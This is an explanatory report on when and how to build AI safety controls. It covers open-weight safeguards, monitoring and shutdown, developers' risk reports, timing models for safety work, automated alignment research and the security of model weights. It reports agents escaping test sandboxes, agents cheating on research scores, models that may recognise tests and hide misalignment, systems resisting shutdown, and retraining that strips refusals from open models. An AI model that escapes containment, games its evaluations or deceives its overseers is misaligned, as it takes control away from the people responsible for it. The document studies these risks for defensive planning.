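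Developers could instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can remove harmful material from the training data, which seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But filtering a huge, multilingual collection of text is expensive and produces errors. Another approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose a particular ability. Current unlearning methods are often easy to reverse and can damage other abilities.

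### Models with public weights

Most safeguards against misuse depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters or account monitoring, and can train it further to undo its refusals, probably without the developer ever knowing.

Removing dangerous material before training is the most promising control for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that even versions retrained for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds.

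This is encouraging, but a method that worked on one model may not work on more capable ones. An attacker can supply some of the missing material, and a more capable model may need less of it. Researchers still find it hard to test how much retraining a safeguard can withstand.

If the safeguard fails, hosting platforms can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but motivated people can keep or share their own. Developers can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

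Some people suggest judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what is already available. This avoids blocking models that add no risk, but small increases accumulate. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% would together raise it by about 63%, even if each looked acceptable when it was released.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, people have at most about a year between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its arrival in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Work on any surrounding control that takes longer than that, such as replacing vulnerable equipment in hospitals, has to start before the ability appears anywhere.

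### Monitoring, isolation and the ability to stop a system

Monitoring software can read a user's messages, a model's answers, its written reasoning or signals from inside the model. Bengio and colleagues report that such monitors are often effective but least dependable against attacks designed to defeat them. Adding a human reviewer is only a limited help, because people tend to trust an AI's output too much and are too slow for many decisions.

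Investigators may also have more material than they can read. METR (2026) reports that after agents breached their isolation during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the breach. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigators don't believe that this agent deceived them, but they have no way to confirm it.

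OpenAI has said its teams saw signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May, about two months before the breach.

People disagree about how much it would help to isolate agents better. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes. Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Both could be right, since stronger isolation might have stopped July's agents and still fail against next year's. That is a good reason both to fix known weaknesses now and to research why agents look for them.

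Whether a system can be stopped depends heavily on where it is running and what it is doing. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Within days of Fable 5's public release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, and the company took it offline. Withdrawal is one of the few controls tested on a leading model under real conditions.

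Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. Stopping a single agent mid-task is harder than withdrawing a model, because reviewers may not see the problem until the agent has finished. Companies already know how to hold risky actions for approval, but the delay makes the agent less useful.

There is no accepted method for shutting down a highly capable system that tries to avoid being switched off. MIRI's work on corrigibility did not produce one, and successful shutdowns of cooperative models are weak evidence about what would happen with a model that resists.

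### Goals, interpretability and formal verification

Developers judge a model's goals mainly by its behaviour. This test is limited because a model that has the goals its developer intended and a model that has learned what evaluators reward may behave identically until the stakes change.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer can argue that its models are safe without directly testing their goals. One of its central claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour across the board without the company knowing. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models the report covers, and its alignment tests. It judges that each argument supports a weaker conclusion than the overall claim, with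 two supporting the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they do not fail for the same reason. A misaligned model that was good at recognising tests could do well in the alignment assessment, and earlier models with the same skill could have made the company's past experience look reassuring too. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also says that if a model had hidden misalignment of this kind, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so a lot depends on the evidence about the model's goals.

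METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

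The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during the company's review.

The reason the risk is low matters more for planning controls than the verdict itself. Safety that comes from limited ability disappears as models improve, and developers are working hard to improve them. Anthropic would then need better evidence about its models' goals or stronger safeguards against bad goals. According to METR, it did not have enough of either in August.

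Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the calculations inside a model represent, could eventually provide some of this evidence. In one proof of concept, interpretability tools helped evaluators find a language model's harmful behaviours. Anthropic began examining its models' internal activity in 2025 to study their awareness of their situation and their "intent". However, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that such methods were uncommon and that nobody had shown them to be competitive with other kinds of evaluation. It is useful when a tool finds signs of deception, but finding none is weak evidence of honesty unless the tool would have detected deception if it were there.

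Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a system satisfies a stated condition. Existing proofs do not scale to large models, assume that test conditions match real use, and have not been tested against many kinds of attacker. AI that is good at mathematics may make long proofs much less work to produce. It would help less with deciding what to prove, because "this model will not harm anyone" has no agreed mathematical definition. Formal verification therefore looks more promising for the software around a model, such as a sandbox, than for the model itself, because conditions like "this program cannot write to that folder" can be defined mathematically.

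### AI used inside laboratories

An AI agent that works for its developer may have access to training code, unreleased models and even the software that monitors it. Outsiders have only recently begun to examine this use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic reviews agents before using them internally, monitors them and blocks some of their actions.

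A company that has these procedures may not always follow them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August. It lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which can teach a model to write misleading reasoning. Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, since other companies may have had similar lapses without publishing them. But the company didn't need new science to know that it should have monitored those agents.

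Written commitments are also weak. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main safety policy, contains no binding provisions on internal use. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable where the science is missing, because a detailed rule might force companies to keep using a bad method. It is a much weaker reason to have no binding rule requiring someone to monitor every agent with sensitive access.

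The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the most recent broad comparison of companies. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in that area, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

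The grades are a rough guide. They depend mostly on public information up to 3 June, only five companies answered the institute's survey, and the experts could not assess how well companies protect their model weights. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing about policy.

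The institute's specific findings are more useful for planning than its letter grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. xAI had set numerical thresholds but had no procedure connecting a breach to a release decision. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. The institute also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company, rather than afterwards. Companies could fix all of these problems without a scientific advance.

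## How to decide what to develop now and what to leave until later

A company that has overlooked some of its AI agents can start monitoring them today. Controls that need new research are harder to schedule, because the same few researchers could work on any of them, and some of what they build will turn out to suit the wrong kind of system. A planner can do most of the sorting with four questions about each control:

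1. Does it depend on the future system's design?
2. Is there a substitute model, meaning an existing, weaker AI system on which people can develop and test it?
3. How long is its lead time?
4. Would it be useful anyway, even if the dangerous system came decades late or never came?

Work should start now on a control that takes years to build, doesn't depend on the design and would be useful anyway. A control that depends heavily on the design and takes only weeks to build can wait. When the answers conflict, it usually helps to divide the control into parts and ask the same questions about each part.

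### Three controls sorted

The table applies the questions to a power company's plan for running the grid by hand, a detector for signs of deception in one future model's internal activations, and a way to shut down a system that resists. The lead times are rough guesses.

| Question | Running the grid by hand | Deception detector for one future model | Shutting down a system that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
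| Depends on the system's design? | Hardly | Completely | Heavily |
| Substitute model? | Yes, the agents in use today | For the method, but not for the finished detector | Only poor ones |
| Lead time | Years | Weeks or months | Unknown, probably long |
| Useful anyway? | Yes | No | Slightly |
| When to start | Now | When the model exists | Now, on some parts |

The power company's staff need a long time to learn and practise the manual procedures. But the procedures depend little on whether the agents being disconnected are language models or something nobody has invented yet. The plan would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

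Developers cannot finish the detector early, because similar internal activity can mean different things in different models. They can work out the general method on today's models, then fit the detector to the new model once it exists. If the fitting takes six weeks, the company has to reserve six weeks between the end of training and the first internal use, or it will probably skip the control. Yudkowsky asked anyone who wants to wait to provide this kind of schedule.

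It is hard to decide when to develop a way of shutting down a system that resists. The work would take a long time, which is a reason to start now, but most of the other considerations favour waiting. Researchers could already agree on what counts as a successful shutdown, train a small model to resist so they can practise on it, and give data-centre staff a way to cut the power that doesn't rely on software. The final mechanism would have to wait until people know more about the system.

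The question about substitute models probably deserves the most weight, because the early safety work that people could test on existing systems has influenced developers much more than MIRI's theory has. The question about usefulness is the easiest to answer too generously, since people who want to build a control can nearly always think of another use for it. A stricter version is whether anyone who did not believe in AGI would pay for the control.

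### What early work gains and loses

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out the general reasons for working early or late on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance what work will be needed. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She could have achieved more by waiting until she knew this.

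Ord gave four reasons for doing some work early:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction and changing it. The sooner people do this, the less effort they waste.
- Self-improvement, such as training staff or making an organisation more efficient, pays off in every later year.
- Growth brings in people or money, which then bring in more. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
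- Serial depth is the number of steps that people must do one after another, so that adding workers does not shorten the job. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. The post-quantum standards, which needed years of attempts to break them, suggest that serial work can take longer.

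He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. He therefore recommended building general resources first and leaving most work on particular risks for later decades. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, make the subject academically respectable or attract people to it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published two years later, fits that exception quite well because it did more to define a field than to solve its problems.

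The figure of one tenth, which people still cite, depends on how far away the danger is. Ord used surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and his median forecast is now 2038, so by his own reasoning much specific research should no longer wait.

### A worked example

How much nearsightedness matters depends on how much a delay would cost. Suppose a dangerous system will arrive in month 12, month 30 or month 60, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and that a control against it takes 24 months to build. (These numbers are invented.)

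If work starts now, the control will be ready in month 24, in time for advanced AI to arrive in month 30 (probability 0.3) or month 60 (probability 0.4), so the chance of being ready is 0.7. If work starts in a year, the control will be ready in month 36, which is in time only for the month 60 arrival, and the chance falls to 0.4.

The benefit of waiting is that people will know more about the system. Suppose that work started in a year still has a 20% chance of being misdirected, so that the finished control does not suit the system that arrives. Waiting then gives a 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 chance of a control that is both ready and suitable. If work started now has a chance *m* of being misdirected, starting now gives 0.7 × (1 − *m*). The two options are equal when

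*m* = 1 − 0.32/0.7 ≈ 0.54.

Starting now is therefore better unless early work has more than about a 54% chance of being misdirected.

Ord's figure would reverse the result. If early work keeps only a tenth of its value, starting now gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and waiting is much better. But he was comparing work done decades apart. For his figure to apply here, the chance of misdirection would have to fall from 90% to 20% in a single year, which seems unlikely unless people expect to learn something specific, such as the design of the next model.

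A better plan than either of these is to start now on work that any version of the control would need, such as hiring a team and building test equipment, and to choose the design later. If this work fills the first 12 months, the team could choose the design in month 12, with the same 20% chance of misdirection as if it had waited. The control would still be ready in month 24, and the chance of success would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. That is higher than the chance from waiting, and higher than the chance from committing to a design today whenever an early choice has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Not every control can be divided this neatly, but it is worth checking whether the work can be split before debating when to start.

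A longer lead time does not always strengthen the case for starting today. If a control takes 36 months to develop, starting now would finish it in month 36, and starting in a year would finish it in month 48. Either date would be too late for a system that arrives in month 30 and early enough for one that arrives in month 60, so in those cases the delay would make no difference. Real forecasts spread the probability over many dates, so a delay nearly always adds some risk, but how much depends on how likely the system is to arrive between the two finishing dates.

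None of these plans helps if the system arrives in month 12. To cover that 30% chance, the planner needs a cruder control that people can set up within a year, or an agreement to delay using the system.

### Other people's work

The example also leaves out what everyone else will do. If AI arrives late, many more people will have had time to work on the problem. If it arrives early, the people working now may be the only ones who can help. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues from this difference that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early.

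His argument starts from uncertainty about whether the problem will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Given that uncertainty, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year is therefore worth about a hundred times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 1,000.

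Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI that arrives soon (S), within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that arrives later (L), 20 to 70 years away. In his first model, the ratio of their values is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, allowing for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total amount of work the problem will receive before the deadline. He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates and took the medians. The median estimates were that early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival.

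His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total work done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on, so the time left before the deadline no longer matters. The ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where *h* is the work people have already done on each problem. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

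The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimate of each quantity and about 150 with the highest. The figure of 3.3 is therefore unreliable, especially now. Early arrival looks much more likely than it did in 2015, which raises the value of preparing for it, but far more people are also preparing, which lowers the value of adding one more. The model is still useful for showing that a planner needs to estimate both the likelihood of early arrival and the number of people preparing for it. An urgent control may be a poor choice for the next researcher if hundreds of people at the leading laboratories are already building it.

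### How quickly to spend the money

Funders face a similar problem, since money they don't spend can earn interest. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this problem for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Their model has a single funder who decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on gaining influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

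A simplified version, which leaves out influence, has three parts:

- Money *M* grows at the interest rate *r* and falls with spending *x*, so dM/dt = rM − x.
- Research *R* grows with spending, but with diminishing returns, so dR/dt = x^η, where η is less than 1. Cook and Corlouer used 0.3, which means that doubling the spending makes research grow only 23% faster.
- The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))). It rises slowly when people have done little research, steeply around the level R₀, and slowly again after that.

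The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the spending pattern that maximizes the total. In the full model, research can also go out of date, and influence can become more expensive as other groups compete for it.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were collectively spending at most 3% of their capital each year, should spend between 5% and 35%. The highest rate was for a hard problem with AGI expected around 2030. For a problem of medium difficulty with AGI expected around 2040, the best rate was about 12%. The lowest rates were for a hard problem with AGI expected around 2050, because the funder did better to save until it could afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

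They also added a fire alarm, a clear signal that AGI was six months away. If the funder could spend a tenth of its remaining money in that time, the expected chance of success rose by 36%. The best rate of spending before the alarm also rose, even though the alarm might seem a reason to save. One possible reason is that last-minute money achieves more when earlier research has already brought the funder to the steep part of the curve.

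The exact percentages are weak evidence. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It leaves out most research that other people pay for, which the two thought was probably its biggest weakness. It also assumes that the funder cannot change when AGI arrives. The starting budget came from an estimate of the wealth available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after publication. With a much smaller budget, the best strategy in the model is to save more.

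The best spending schedule was usually only 5–15% better than spending just the investment returns. A funder who is clearly spending too slowly should speed up, but would gain little from choosing between spending rates of 11% and 13%.

### Planning for several dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 and gave more weight to the chance that AI would arrive soon. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to choose between short and long forecasts, and that people should plan for the whole range. He estimates that it will take between 3 and 100 years to reach AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

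Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. A minister who hears that experts disagree may pick whichever date is most convenient, or may wait for them to agree. They probably won't agree until the system is about to arrive, when only crude responses are left. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord asked Robert Wiblin to imagine a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan because it could not build defences in time for an early eruption. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the ten years if it gets them.

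Long projects can keep more of their value under this uncertainty than people expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. In *Broad Timelines* he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it is still the best about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives early.

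That guess depends on his forecast. Someone who gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving within five years should cut the book's value to a fifth, so the book would be worth writing only if it were more than five times as good as a quick project. The same method works for both people, and it is more useful than asking whether timelines are "short" or "long".

Ord also points out that politics will change along with the technology. By 2035, different companies could lead the field, the geopolitical order could be different, and nobody knows who will be president. The question of whether a control depends on a particular design should therefore cover institutions as well as software. For example, it would be risky to spend ten years on a control that works only while three particular American companies lead the field.

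Ord recommends that individuals specialise rather than try to prepare for every possible arrival date, and that funders and governments look at the whole portfolio of work. He thinks governments still give far too little attention to early arrival, but he suspects that too many people already working on AI risk are betting on the next year or two.

### Leaving the research to AI

There is another reason to wait if AI systems will soon do research better and more cheaply than people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs dramatically, searching by hand today has limited value, because AI will soon produce far more results. The same could be true of much research on safety controls.

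The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the fullest case for using AI in this way in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to have the goals that people intend. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of research, and people may have to do it quickly.
2. Human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on people, safety research will probably fall too far behind.
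3. An AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence.
4. People should therefore aim for the AI researcher first and use it to help with the rest.

The third step is hard to dispute, since anyone who could make a superintelligence safe could presumably do the same for something weaker. It is less clear whether making the weaker system safe is much easier. Carlsmith thinks it is, but he lists several ways the plan could fail. People might be unable to judge the research, the AI might deliberately sabotage it, or developers might not give the research enough time and computing power. He also thinks slowing AI development would remain extremely important.

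Even if the plan works, some tasks cannot wait for it. Forethought describes several kinds:

- Some dangers arrive before the AI that could deal with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More capable AI would be of no help later if the same group controlled it.
- Some opportunities close. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could last for decades.
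- Some work takes time for reasons that AI would do little to change. People have to negotiate treaties, serve out terms of office and learn enough to make good decisions.
- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

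Most of these tasks involve institutions, so surrounding controls make up a large part of what people should start early. Controls on the AI researchers themselves cannot wait either. Forethought asked what people could leave to a superintelligence that already had the right goals, and people have to reach that point first.

### Checking the work

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it, because much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test shows about an AI's behaviour when the stakes are real. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice, because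 people correct the others.

Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own, and an automated researcher then writes ten reassuring papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong and would make them worthless if it were, the chance is about 5%. The conclusion could therefore be too optimistic by a factor of fifty even if every paper is competent. The danger is greater when copies of one model write all the papers, since they are likely to share blind spots.

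Research by humans has these problems too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Most sciences overcome them because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, researchers might not discover a mistake until someone releases a dangerous system.

Carlsmith accepts much of this but is more hopeful. He thinks people have a good record of judging experimental science and a much weaker one with subjects, such as philosophy, where they can only think about the answer. He would therefore automate experimental safety research first and use it to find better ways of checking everything else. He also expects commercial pressure to help somewhat, because companies that want AI to do other kinds of research will need ways to check that work too. The two sides largely agree about which research is hard to check, but disagree about whether progress on the easier kind will help with the harder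 kind in time.

### Results from 2026

Early experiments show that AI can already do some safety research very well. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Each method scored 0 if the stronger model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

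The best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method made no statistically significant difference. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the stronger model to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

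In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get round refusals. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them over many rounds. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

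Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods, while the humans could not, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so they can be worth using even if they are no better per attempt.

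In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to make an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 safer. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is the closest anyone has publicly come to carrying out the plan to have each AI make its successor safe, although the difference in ability was small and the score covered only the ten chosen problems.

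Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the runs. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that monitoring caught most of the cheating, because attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

Agents have done much worse without a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When reviewers pointed out a flaw in the research, the agents mostly added a caveat and carried on.

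Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The team, which included the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan, mainly used Opus 4.8 and repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar results. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2027. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) also found that people were still pivotal to research on creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents could not reliably locate cheating in research.

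This seems to conflict with the August experiment, where starting from a human idea gave the agents no advantage. The results probably differ because people had already chosen the benchmarks for the August experiment. Once someone has decided what to measure, agents can search for ways to improve the score far faster than people can. Deciding what to measure is still mostly human work, and Anthropic says evaluation design is becoming the key bottleneck in alignment research.

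Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, uses this division to argue that safety researchers have little reason to hurry the automation of experiments. AI companies will automate them anyway, because they need the same abilities to make AI more capable. Safety researchers should instead work on what will make the automated experiments useful, such as better measures of whether a system is safe. A researcher who spends 2027 adjusting training methods by hand may find that an agent can repeat the year's work in a weekend. It would be more useful to find a good test for a kind of deception that nobody can yet measure, because agents could then use the test in their experiments.

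Automation may also help less with harder problems. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and may be so rare that researchers need many long runs to see them. Faster agents would not shorten those runs much. The equipment and tests for such problems will take a long time to prepare even if AI does all the thinking, so people should start on them before AI is ready to do the research.

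The checking methods also need early work, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing them on existing models. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a human research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, let it continue the project, and compare its conclusions with what the humans eventually found. They could also tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many a team of reviewers catches with AI help. If the reviewers miss a large share of the planted errors, it would be unwise to rely on them to find accidental ones.

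## Controls outside the AI system: security, chips, verification and agent identification

Some controls hardly depend on how a future AI system will work. A guarded building, a record of which chips ran which program and a way to trace an agent to its owner should be useful whether the system is a language model or something new. These controls also tend to take a long time to put in place, because they involve construction, chip manufacturing or agreements between governments. Both are reasons to start early, although some of the controls are much closer to working than others.

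### Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as freely as if its developer had published them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels (SLs), based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system at that level should usually be able to stop.

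| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or low-priority attacks | Weights stay on servers; outsiders review the security |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
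| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave a building slows the theft of a model because its weights are large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the building's only outside connection carries one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, even with full control of the computers inside. A research team could still read the model's written answers at that speed. A service with millions of users would need a much faster connection, and some of RAND's experts doubted that such limits could work without badly disrupting legitimate use.

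RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". A company can keep its weights on an isolated network, but it makes money by connecting the model to the internet, and nobody could defend a connected system against the most capable states with off-the-shelf products. RAND wanted engineers to develop hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, like the devices banks use to hold cryptographic keys. It estimated that the measures needed for SL5 might take around five years to develop and install, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Companies could adopt most of RAND's urgent recommendations, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights, within about a year.

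The experts disagreed much more about the higher security levels than the lower ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would be enough, and nobody has tested it against the attackers it is meant to stop.

Planning has advanced a lot since then. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants leading companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on what companies have to start years ahead, such as secure buildings and new chip features. The computers that hold the weights would sit in an enclave inside a larger network with no outside connection, and only code that the company had tested and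 signed could run there. The task force wants companies to prepare so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to work this way now.

Thiergart and colleagues list three unanswered questions that could change the whole design: whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. If the links can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several data centres.

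A narrower version of SL5 may already be possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that would only run models that are already trained, and finds that engineers could build it today with proven technology. Its software would be fixed and its connections very limited, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. It would not suit a popular chatbot or a laboratory that changes its models every day.

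Actual security at the companies has improved much less. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the task force guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The first assessment was one person's estimate and the second came from two unnamed people, so the comparison is rough. But neither suggests that the companies are close to stopping a determined state, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have unreleased models that a state would badly want.

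Governments have begun to help. In July NIST (2026) held a workshop on data-centre security, where the task force presented its standard, and has since published a draft analysis of the gaps in current practice, as *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, goes further and proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

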